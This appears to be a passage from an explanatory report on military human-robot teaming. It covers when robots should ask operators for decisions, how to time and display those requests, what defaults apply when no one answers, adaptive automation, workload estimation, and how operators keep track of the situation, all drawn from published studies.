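If the robot at the bridge reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time, it will cross or turn back without asking and lose 12 minutes on average, when asking would have taken 8. If it reports 80 per cent confidence but is right 95 per cent of the time, it will ask when it should have acted alone. It then loses 8 minutes instead of an average of 3, and takes up the operator's attention unnecessarily.

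Underconfidence is easier to discover than overconfidence, because operators will complain about needless requests. An overconfident robot doesn't send a request when it should, so the operator may learn of the problem only after something has gone wrong, if at all. Developers who adjust the threshold for asking in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the robot ask too rarely.

Software that recognises objects in images is often overconfident. Chuan Guo and colleagues found this in the classifiers they tested for *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), though a simple adjustment after training corrected much of the error. But Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that calibration got worse as the images became less like the training data. A robot may therefore be well calibrated on a test range but overconfident when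 it most needs to ask, such as in smoke or snow, or when an enemy has put out decoys.

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues tried to make the trigger for asking a person more dependable. They used a language model to score the actions a robot might take, tested it on situations where they knew the right action, and set a cut-off that the right action would pass in a chosen share of cases, such as 85 per cent. In use, the robot acts if only one action passes the cut-off and asks a person to choose if several do. The chosen share is statistically guaranteed only if new situations resemble the test ones, and an enemy will try to create situations that differ from them.

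Poor calibration can also affect what the operator sees. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a display that gave a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low, so that the operator wouldn't have to read about routine events. In one of the test videos, a drone had high confidence that it had detected mist when there wasn't any, so viewers got only a brief notice and had less evidence to help them catch the mistake.

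### Decisions reserved for people

Under the rule for when to ask, a robot consults its operator only to reduce errors. Once the robot makes no more errors than the operator, the expected gain from asking is zero or negative, so the robot never asks. Setting a very large penalty for errors doesn't change this, because the penalty is multiplied by an expected reduction in errors that is zero or negative.

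Reducing errors is only one reason to involve a person in a decision to attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people also believe someone should take responsibility for a decision to kill, even if software would choose the wrong target less often. A rule based on minutes or errors can't settle whether they are right.

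Where the law or an army's own policy reserves a decision for a person, the robot therefore needs a fixed rule that makes it stop and ask, however confident it is. For other decisions, it can still calculate whether asking is worth the interruption. Avoiding ten needless questions about puddles and fences would give the operator more time to consider whether to fire.

### Asking more than once

A robot that asks a person for a decision doesn't have to wait indefinitely for an answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) criticised designs that transferred a decision to a person once and left it with them. They point out that a person's answer can prevent a serious mistake, but a robot that does nothing while it waits can disrupt the rest of its team.

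Their alternative is a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that depends on what happens. Some steps pass the decision to a person or back to the machine, and others change the team's arrangements to buy time. The supply robot could ask its operator about the bridge and, after three minutes without an answer, tell the vehicles behind it to slow down. It could then ask a second operator, and choose a route itself if nobody had answered after ten minutes.

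The researchers learned why this matters from software assistants that arranged meetings for their research group. One assistant mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user hadn't replied within a time limit. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it was following a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The bridge example shows roughly how long a robot should wait. An answer is worth 9 minutes to the robot, and each further minute of waiting delays it by 1 minute. Leaving aside the operator's time, waiting one more minute is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an answer in that minute is above 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. An operator who usually replies within two minutes but has been silent for ten is probably busy, absent or out of contact. The chance of an answer in the next minute may then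 be too low to justify waiting, and the robot should move on to its next step.

*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended the idea to many drones supervised by a few people. A small program carries each open decision around the group and either finds a person to make it or makes it itself. This could stop requests from piling up with one operator, but everyone in the group would need to know which decisions the program may make alone.

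In *Robot, Asker of Questions* (2003), Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur describe vehicles that ask people for help with judgments their software makes poorly. A vehicle might send a picture of an obstacle and ask whether it can drive through, since its sensors may not distinguish tall grass from a wall. Each question has a priority and an expiry time, and the system takes into account whether the person is an expert. If no answer comes in time, the vehicle continues as well as it can.

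This suits operators with other work to do, because a question they can ignore is less demanding than a robot that stays stuck until they respond. It would not suit reserved decisions, where a robot must not treat the person's answer as optional advice. Fong and his colleagues' evaluations were small, so they suggest the design can work but don't show how much it would reduce workload.

### Choosing the moment to interrupt

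Daniel McFarlane, who studied interruptions for the US Navy, distinguished four ways to time a request:

- Immediate: the request appears at once and demands an answer.
- Negotiated: the system announces a request, and the person chooses when to deal with it.
- Mediated: software waits until it judges that the person can be interrupted.
- Scheduled: requests arrive at set times.

McFarlane compared four methods of interrupting people in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (2002). Thirty-six people played a computer game in which they had to catch falling figures while a matching task interrupted them. None of the methods was best at everything. People did well at the game when they could choose when to answer, but they took longer to start the matching task. Immediate interruptions got faster responses but disrupted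 the game. McFarlane recommended letting people choose when to answer unless a small delay would matter.

Negotiated requests therefore suit a robot that can safely wait, while one on an exposed hillside needs to interrupt the operator. Mediated requests need software that can detect how busy the operator is, which is hard. Fixed decision points make scheduling easier because a robot can, for example, warn the operator two minutes before it reaches the river.

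Such a warning may also help the operator return to other work afterwards. In *Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task* (2003), Gregory Trafton and colleagues found that people who had eight seconds' warning of an interruption resumed their main task faster than people who had none. Those who were warned could use the time to note what they had been about to do.

Interruptions take time and can also cause mistakes. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Erik Altmann, Trafton and Zach Hambrick had 300 people carry out a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it.

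Soldiers take about that long to answer a simple question from a robot. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, tested 29 soldiers from the officer school at Fort Benning. The soldiers watched a simulated town for armed people while a robot in another street asked every 15 to 20 seconds which route to take or which building to watch. On average, they took 3.8 to 5.1 seconds to answer.

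Those answers took little time, but the experiment couldn't measure how the requests affected the soldiers' main task, because the simulation paused whenever a request appeared. Nobody could pass by unseen while a soldier was looking at the robot's picture. The tripled error rate may not apply to watching for threats, which doesn't involve a fixed series of steps. It would apply more directly to a soldier working through a radio procedure or preparing a weapon.

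In another part of the experiment, the soldiers decided when to check on the robot, and the town didn't pause. They requested about 12.9 reports on each stretch of road when people appeared at a moderate rate, and 9.2 when people appeared twice as often. Checking less when busy protects the soldiers' main task, but it also means that a busy operator may not look when the robot is in trouble.

### Helping the operator choose a robot

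When several robots need attention, software can also suggest which one to help first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, using simulated robots that collected objects from a building. Participants had eight minutes. They scored a point for each object collected and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end.

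In their first study, 16 people did best with four to six robots. With eight, most people sent too many into the building and couldn't get them all out. They could have left two robots outside and scored as well as with six, but only three people did this. The researchers then built a model of the task and used it to calculate which robots an operator should help at each stage. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they helped the robots it selected.

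Twelve people tested the advice with eight robots. In one version they chose robots freely. In another, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, they pressed a "Next" button and the software chose for them.

The scores did not differ significantly. People reported a lower workload when the software chose, probably because they had one less thing to decide. But they spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose freely. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the time people needed to understand the situation of a robot they hadn't selected. Eight of the 12 liked this version least, and eight preferred the highlighted recommendations, although they followed those only about 60 per cent of the time.

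Software that directs an operator's attention can therefore lower workload without improving the result, and can also annoy the operator. A small change in equipment also made the model's original predictions inaccurate. Before the second study, the researchers had upgraded a computer, which made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. A model of soldiers in combat would have to account for much larger changes.

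A more recent system adds a cue when the operator seems to have missed something. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most of them in military training, protected a simulated convoy with three drones and a strike team. An eye tracker followed where they looked on the main display. If they didn't look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display added a message, a change of colour or a flashing box.

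Each student did one run with these cues and one without. Scores were significantly higher with the cues overall, but the order of the runs mattered. Students who started without cues did much better in their second run, while students who started with them scored about the same in both. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may need some practice before the cues help them. Practice and the cues may also have each helped by a similar amount. Students who started without cues would then have had both advantages in their second run, while the others would have had the cues in their first run and practice in their second.

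Twice in each run, the researchers took the students away for another task. The cues didn't significantly reduce the time the students needed to make a decision when they came back. The median for complex decisions was 11 seconds without cues and 7 seconds with them. For simple decisions, it was 4 seconds without cues and 5 seconds with them.

The study doesn't show whether the cues lowered workload. The students didn't rate their workload, and their pupil size was similar with and without the cues. In interviews, 88 per cent said they hadn't noticed the cues. That suggests the cues weren't annoying, but also makes it harder to explain how they helped.

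### What the request should show

Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what a machine should tell its operator. Its three levels follow Endsley's account of situation awareness:

| Level | What the display explains | Example at the damaged bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the robot is doing and plans to do | It has stopped and proposes to cross |
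| 2 | Why | The road surface looks intact, and the other route is long |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | It should be across in two minutes, with an 80 per cent chance that this is the right choice |

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with only the first level of information, eight with the first two levels, and eight with all three.

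Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that alerts during the experiment supported the software's recommended plan in 63 per cent of the missions and the alternative in the rest. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right in those 63 per cent. To do better, participants had to recognise when the recommendation no longer fitted the situation.

Operators accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones when the software gave them two or three levels of information instead of one. They trusted the software more when they had all three levels. The extra information did not increase their workload or response times.

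The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can improve an operator's decisions without making the job harder. But its third level combined predictions with information about uncertainty, so it couldn't show which of them helped. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the two. According to Barnes and colleagues, showing uncertainty improved decisions further, mainly by helping people reject bad recommendations, but did not significantly increase trust.

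Other tests of uncertainty information have had mixed results. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that people performed better when a display showed uncertainty, but seemed to find the display less usable. In experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, showing the robot's reasons and predictions increased trust, but adding uncertainty did not help. Designers therefore can't assume that a confidence figure will be useful in every display. The figure will also mislead the operator if it doesn't match how often the robot is right.

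Barber's experiment shows that the design of an arrow can affect how well soldiers answer a robot's question about a route. One display used short arrows that showed only the direction of each option. The other used longer arrows that showed where each route led and whether it met an obstacle. Soldiers chose correctly 55 per cent of the time with the short arrows and 72 per cent with the long ones. They also rated the long arrows as more mentally demanding, at 21 out of 100 compared with 13, though both scores are low.

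For questions about buildings, soldiers chose correctly 57 per cent of the time when the display put boxes around the candidates, and 45 per cent when it also greyed out the area around them and added detail to the aerial view. The soldiers rated the second display as more usable, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have picked the display that produced more mistakes.

These results also affect whether the robot should ask at all. Even with the better route display, soldiers were wrong 28 per cent of the time. If the operator at the damaged bridge did no better, the robot would make fewer mistakes alone, and asking would not be worthwhile even if the operator answered instantly. The assumed 5 per cent error rate with help is realistic only if the request contains what the operator needs to decide.

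### When there is too much to read

An explanation is less useful if the operator doesn't have time to read it. In the convoy simulations that Barnes and colleagues summarise, short explanations of a suggested route change made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but unnecessary information made them perform worse.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment is sometimes hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations don't add to workload. They recruited 78 people online, and each watched one of five 90-second videos of four drones on a search. The viewers then described what had happened and rated their workload.

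| What happened in the video | Median workload |
|---|---|
| One drone mistook an object for a person | 66 |
| One drone correctly reported mist | 72.5 |
| Two events, one of them misread, with short explanations | 86 |
| Two events, one of them misread, with detailed explanations | 84.5 |
| Two events, both correctly reported, with one drone asking for manual control | 74 |

Viewers rated their workload at about 85 for the videos with two events and a mistake, compared with 66 for the easiest one. Ratings were almost the same for short and detailed explanations, so longer explanations did not cause the difference. The median was only 74 for the video with two events and no mistakes, so the number of events does not fully explain it either. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that viewers of that video had less need to look back and forth between the map and the drones' cameras.

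This result is compatible with Mercado's, because a fuller explanation left workload about the same in both. Workload rose in this experiment when viewers had to follow two drones at once and one of them was wrong, whereas Mercado's participants considered one recommendation at a time.

Detailed explanations seemed to reduce understanding. With short explanations, 64 per cent of viewers understood both events, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. With about 16 people per video, the difference is only two or three people and could easily be due to chance. Many viewers complained that things happened too fast, and only about a fifth checked the cameras of both drones.

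The workload scores are hard to compare with those from other studies because the researchers left out physical demand, a rating that usually lowers the average. If the viewers had rated it at zero, a score of 86 would have fallen to about 72. The viewers also had no training and couldn't slow the drones down or answer them.

An explicit request seems easier to notice than a report. In the fifth video, a controller icon blinked beside the drone that needed manual control. Six of the seven drone experts who also watched the videos noticed the problem and said they would have taken over. Designers can therefore keep routine reports short and save the strongest signals and the fullest explanation for the robot that needs an answer.

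### If nobody answers

Every request needs a default, which is what the robot does if nobody answers in time. It can wait, withdraw or proceed.

| Default | What the robot does | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stays where it is, or circles, without taking the action | The action is irreversible and the robot is safe | It blocks other vehicles, runs low on power or becomes a target |
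| Withdraw | Returns to its base or to the last safe place | Staying is dangerous and the way back is clear | It loses sight of what it found, or someone follows it home |
| Proceed | Acts on its own choice | A mistake would be cheap, or delay would be worse than a mistake | It makes a serious mistake that nobody has checked |

Most small drones return to their launch point or land if the battery runs low, and many do the same if they lose the signal. Agrawal and colleagues found a case where this would be wrong, in discussions with the US Navy about searching for sailors who had fallen overboard. If a drone that could float found someone when no other help was near, flying home could mean losing the person again. The drone would instead stay until its battery ran out, then land on the water and serve as a beacon. An operator could still order it home.

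Some missile defences fire automatically unless an operator overrides them before a critical time limit, according to Barnes and colleagues. This makes sense if the incoming missile will otherwise hit within seconds. It would be much harder to justify for a robot that has found a parked vehicle, because waiting another minute rarely has such serious consequences. Acting by default also doesn't guarantee that a person has approved the action, so it can't be used for decisions that law or policy reserves for people.

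At the damaged bridge, the robot loses an average of 12 minutes if it proceeds. If it would lose 40 minutes by withdrawing, proceeding is better than withdrawing, and better than waiting once an answer seems unlikely. But if a wrong choice could drop the robot and its cargo into the river, proceeding could easily become the worst of the three options. The default should therefore depend on the decision, and one robot may need several defaults.

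The operator has to know what each robot will do if it gets no answer. If one robot will wait and another will cross a bridge in 90 seconds, the second needs an answer sooner, even if the first has been waiting longer. Each request should therefore show the deadline and the default action next to the choices, so that the operator doesn't have to remember them for each robot.

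## Should a robot's autonomy rise and fall with the operator's load?

In simulations, people usually report less workload when automation takes over more of the task at busy moments. The evidence is much weaker outside the laboratory, mainly because how busy a person is is hard to measure automatically. Extra automation works best when something easy to detect triggers it, such as the number of aircraft on a screen.

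The supply robot at the damaged bridge is a simple example of varying autonomy, because it is less likely to ask for help when its operator is busy. This works only if the robot has information on how busy the operator is.

### Who changes the level

In adaptive automation, the system changes how much of the work it does, while in adaptable automation the person makes that change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) groups both under "flexible autonomy". An ordinary autopilot is neither, because it does the same job no matter how busy the pilot is.

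With adaptable automation, the operator controls the level of automation, but has to notice when they need help and then set it up. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, warn that this gives an overtaxed pilot another task. Adaptive automation avoids that task by changing the level automatically, but it needs a trigger. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe four kinds of trigger, which designers can combine.

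| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The start of a weapon delivery sequence turns on all of an aircraft's defences | Designers have to foresee the event, and the operator may not need help |
| Falling performance | Software starts identifying targets after the operator misses changes on a map | Measuring performance can take minutes |
| Bodily signals | A robot takes over a task when the operator's heartbeat suggests overload | Signals differ between people, and sensors may not survive rough use |
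| A model of the task | Help starts when a model predicts that operators will be overloaded | It treats every operator alike |

An adaptive system can help the operator without giving the robot more autonomy. In the framework of Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), it can also change when tasks arrive or what the display shows. For example, a robot could hold a routine question for two minutes and still leave the decision to the operator.

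### Help for people who miss changes

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested adaptive automation with a robot that stopped for human decisions. Each participant supervised a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle in five-minute missions. The aircraft reported up to 20 possible targets, and the participant had six seconds to identify each one. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, at obstacles or places of interest, and waited for an order to continue or take another route.

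Participants also listened for their call sign and answered yes-or-no questions about the situation. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map moved, and they had to press a key if they noticed.

In the first experiment, 16 people did all this without automation. They noticed 35.2 per cent of the moves that happened while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13.3 per cent of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing to request help. A robot's request for help can therefore cause an operator to miss another change on the same screen.

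In the second experiment, another 16 people each completed four missions in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the static condition, software took over identifying the aircraft's targets halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four moves.

| Condition | Map changes noticed after the halfway point | Situation questions answered correctly after the halfway point | Workload rating, 0 to 100 |
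|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Static | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| Adaptive | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were clearly better than none. Participants noticed significantly more changes and reported significantly less workload with adaptive automation than with static automation, but their scores on the situation questions did not differ significantly between the two. Those scores are hard to interpret because guessing would give about 50 per cent. People in the manual condition may also have left many questions unanswered, in which case the score partly measures how busy they were.

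It is unclear why adaptive automation did better than static automation. The software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including every one with the harder radio task, and participants in those 60 missions got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same results when they excluded the people who hadn't received help. The advantage therefore can't come from giving help only to people who needed it. With adaptive automation, participants noticed about 2.4 more of the 16 changes shown to each of them after the halfway point. That difference is small enough that chance may have contributed, and some unrecognised difference between the conditions may have contributed too.

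The experiment also tested only rising autonomy. Once the software came on, it stayed on until the mission ended.

An earlier study of military air traffic controllers, summarised by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, is better evidence that timing matters. Brian Hilburn and colleagues gave the controllers software that advised them how aircraft should descend. Pupil and heart measurements indicated lower workload when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always available or appeared only in light traffic. The trigger was also dependable, because a computer can count aircraft much more easily than it can judge how busy a person is.

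Ewart de Visser and Parasuraman studied robots again in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (2011), this time with target-recognition software that made mistakes. In one experiment, people and software together did better than either alone. In another, participants had no help, constant help, or adaptive help, which depended on the task load. They reported the lowest workload, the most trust in the software, and the most confidence in themselves with adaptive help. But the experimenters controlled the task load in the simulation, whereas a robot in combat would have to estimate it.

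### The Air Force's comparison

Gloria Calhoun and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory studied people supervising several simulated drones. In their adaptive designs, the software's share of an image-checking task changed with the operator's performance. A later version set the performance thresholds individually. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* lists Calhoun's 2012 work among studies that found benefits such as better performance and lower workload. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes her group's adaptive interfaces as difficult to validate in the real world.

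Brian Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2012). Participants reported more workload when they set the level of automation themselves rather than letting the system set it, but they noticed more changes and felt more confident in their decisions. Choosing the level may have made them pay closer attention to the mission. An army that only wanted to reduce workload would choose the adaptive version, but it might not if operators also needed to notice changes such as the arrival of a second enemy vehicle.

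Calhoun later took a side in this debate with a paper called *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022).

### Calling a play

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Parasuraman proposed a "playbook" method to make adaptable automation less work for the operator. The operator calls up a preset plan, or play, and sets how much of it to delegate. An operator who wants a bridge watched but has no time could call the play and let software choose the vehicles, routes and timing. A less busy operator could choose the vehicles and draw one of the routes by hand.

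*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) proposes, but doesn't test, a display for Army robots designed on this principle. The display offers templates for reconnaissance, surveillance, and finding and destroying roadside bombs. The operator must fill in some details of each plan and can leave the rest to software. During the mission, the operator can also check a faulty robot personally or let the robots handle the problem.

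The main early test, *A Flexible Delegation Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots* (2005), used a simulated game of capture the flag. Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues had people direct up to eight robots with plays, individual movement orders, or both. People did best when they could use both, though they reported slightly more workload. In a further experiment, flexible control helped with four robots but not with eight. People may have been too busy with eight robots to use the choice, which would be a serious problem for a method meant to help busy operators.

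Preparing the plays before the mission avoids some of this, as it did for the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell. The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which adapted its help to the state of the mission, also let helicopter crews decide beforehand when automation should turn on. It passed simulator and flight tests in the 1990s, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo.

### Changes the operator doesn't expect

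Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that an adaptive system may become unpredictable to its user. With a robot that stops and asks, a change in autonomy level without the operator knowing also makes the robot's silence ambiguous. If the robot hasn't asked anything for ten minutes, the route may be clear, or the robot may have started to decide doubtful cases on its own.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulations found no loss of situation awareness, though they accept that practice may differ. They suggest that, at least at first, the system should ask permission before raising the level, or announce the change and go ahead unless the operator objects. Asking permission gives an already overloaded operator another request to handle. An announcement takes less effort, but a busy operator can miss it.

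*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined results from studies of industrial work between 2000 and 2025. Adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance. The paper also reports that trust was healthier when people could see what had changed and quickly override it, and that unexplained or badly timed switching can damage trust. These results may not carry over to combat, where an enemy may be trying to confuse the operator.

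### False readings and the cost of switching

Sensors can misread an operator's load. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017) describes a robot that gave help in response to bodily signals, and stresses how much those signals vary between people. A threshold for triggering help that suits one soldier could leave the help permanently on for another.

Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms if overload is rare. At Fort Campbell, about 3 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of overloaded moments and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 moments it would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 97, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. Extra help with steering during a false alarm might do no harm, but giving the robot extra authority to decide alone would take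 decisions away from an operator who had time to make them.

Measuring performance requires no bodily sensors, but it takes tens of seconds to many minutes. In the 2009 experiment, the software waited two and a half minutes before deciding whether to help. The longest spell of overload at Fort Campbell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, so help delayed that long would have come after more than half of it had passed.

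Switching also takes attention. Taylor (2013) notes in *What to Automate* that changing the level of automation may temporarily reduce the operator's performance. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to take in each change, and the extra automation saves 10 seconds a minute. Turning it on and off again takes up 30 seconds, so it saves time overall only if the overload lasts longer than three minutes. Designers can prevent rapid switching by turning the extra automation on at a high workload and off at a much lower one. The operator then has it for longer than necessary, but knows which tasks the robot is doing.

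Designers also have to choose which functions may become more or less autonomous. Raising autonomy is riskiest for decisions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite experiments in which people followed wrong recommendations from decision aids that were usually right. An overloaded operator has even less time to catch these errors. When a decision is reserved for a person, the system can still take over driving and radio reports to give the operator more time.

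### Estimating load in real time

Vogl and colleagues searched ten years of aviation research and read 133 relevant papers. Most were reviews or proposals, and only 13 used adaptive automation in an actual application. That is little evidence for an idea researchers first proposed in the 1980s.

Recent work has focused on estimating workload quickly enough to act on it. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes software that estimates how much load speaking places on a person. The software analyses five seconds of sound at a time and updates its estimate every second. It extracts seven measures of loudness, pitch, speaking rate and the share of time spent talking, which a neural network turns into a score from 0 to 4. An earlier version ran in real time in an adaptive system.

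Fortune and colleagues collected data from people doing a laboratory task with gauges, fuel tanks, a drifting aircraft and radio calls. They made the task harder or easier every five minutes, partly because bodily signals take time to respond. Radio calls in real operations can change an operator's load much faster.

The scores used to train the network came from a model of the task. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), which predicts workload from wearable sensors during a similar task, also relies on modelled values. Software trained this way may learn to recognise which tasks a person is doing without learning how hard that person finds them. The speech score is zero when nobody is talking, so an operator who is too overloaded to answer the radio would register no speech workload. The system would need other signals to notice the overload.

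Adams's group used its broader workload estimates with the Fort Campbell swarm, but not to control the robots. In Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics* (2023), Adams says the team will "one day" deploy the sensors in the field with first responders. The 2026 convoy simulation adapted its display during the mission based on where people looked, not on an estimate of their workload.

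Event triggers are further along in military use. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that automatically takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The system doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is overloaded, distracted or unconscious. A ground robot could back away from a cliff without waiting for its operator's approval, but no equally simple signal shows when the operator has too many images to judge.

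### Raising autonomy over weeks of training

Autonomy can also rise over a longer period. A unit might drive its robots remotely in the first week, let them follow routes in the second, and later let them choose where to search, in the hope that soldiers will learn what the robots can do before depending on them. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that adaptive automation works only if people are willing to delegate responsibility. But trust is justified only if it matches the robot's reliability, and practice can increase trust without improving that match.

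*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that when a vehicle performed consistently, its operators trusted it more and felt the work was less demanding. In some situations they became less attentive or lost manual skill, while in others their trust helped them stay calm and take over smoothly. A fall in reported workload during training may therefore partly reflect growing comfort, even if the robot needs as much checking as before.

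Trust in one task may not transfer to another. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes test crews who were comfortable with automation during taxiing, when the aircraft moved slowly and the risk was low, although a pilot still sometimes took over, partly from impatience. During the take-off run, the crew needed more trust before they would leave the automation alone. These findings were inferred afterwards from tests designed for other purposes, but they suggest that soldiers wouldn't learn much from weeks of good driving about whether to trust a robot's target recognition.

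A few weeks is also too short to reveal rare errors. If a robot makes 100 decisions a week for four weeks without a serious mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 130, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without an error, or nearly six years at that pace. A hundred robots running the same software could make that many decisions in three weeks, but the result would apply only if the test conditions resembled those of the real mission. Soldiers would then have to rely on test records more than on their own experience.

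Training can teach people how the robot fails, which they might not see in weeks of normal use. Vogl and colleagues recommend exposing pilots to system failures and periodically returning manual control to them. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found some support for this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People who briefly took back an automated monitoring task caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. A unit that never lowers its robots' autonomy would lose that benefit.

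None of these studies compared soldiers whose robots gained autonomy in stages with soldiers whose robots had all of it from the start. A comparison would need to include cases where the robot was wrong, and check whether the soldiers stepped in then and left it alone when it was right. Asking them how much they trusted the robot wouldn't be enough.

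## Does an operator who is asked only now and then stay aware of the situation?

An operator who hears from a robot only occasionally often doesn't know enough to decide quickly when it stops for a decision. In laboratory experiments, people who have handed a task to a machine usually understand less about the task and do worse if the machine then fails. But experienced crews in a nuclear plant simulator did not lose understanding in this way, and some people supervising robots know more about the surroundings when they don't have to steer.

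An operator who drives a robot up a hill learns where the track forks and which slopes are too steep to use. If the robot drives itself and sends a picture from halfway up when it needs a decision, the operator has to work this out after the request arrives. The more the robot does alone, the less its operator is likely to know when it stops for a decision, unless the operator uses the time saved to watch it.

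Steering a robot narrows the operator's attention. In the experiments by Chen, Drexler and colleagues, and in those by Parasuraman and colleagues, people answered questions about the situation more accurately when automation took over part of the work. Those missions lasted 20 minutes or less and gave people plenty to do, so they had good reason to use their spare attention on the mission. An operator who has a gun to fire, or who has nothing to do for an hour, may focus on something else.

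### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers say an operator is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of an automated task and struggle to take it over. In discussions of weapons, being "in the loop" means having power over an action. A soldier who must give approval before a robot fires is in the loop in this second sense, but may still have lost track of what is happening.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that weighs the options and recommends one. The experiment compared five arrangements: the program gave no help, gave advice, acted only with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed its choice, or did everything. Then the program failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

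People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed and had lower situation awareness. They still took in the basic information but understood less of what it meant. Keeping some control over the decisions reduced the loss of awareness. People didn't report less workload at the higher levels of automation.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People have to compare the options when they choose a route themselves, but can skip this when they only read the program's choice. If this is right, showing the operator more information won't solve the problem by itself, because the operator still doesn't need to think about it.

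### Eighteen experiments together

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

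Each experiment received a score for how consistently its results changed as automation increased. A score of +1 means that the measure rose throughout, −1 that it fell throughout, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
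| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and make things worse when it failed. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Li, Wickens and colleagues found one of the clearest cases when they tested a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal conditions. This case combined the largest gain in routine performance with the largest drops in workload and awareness.

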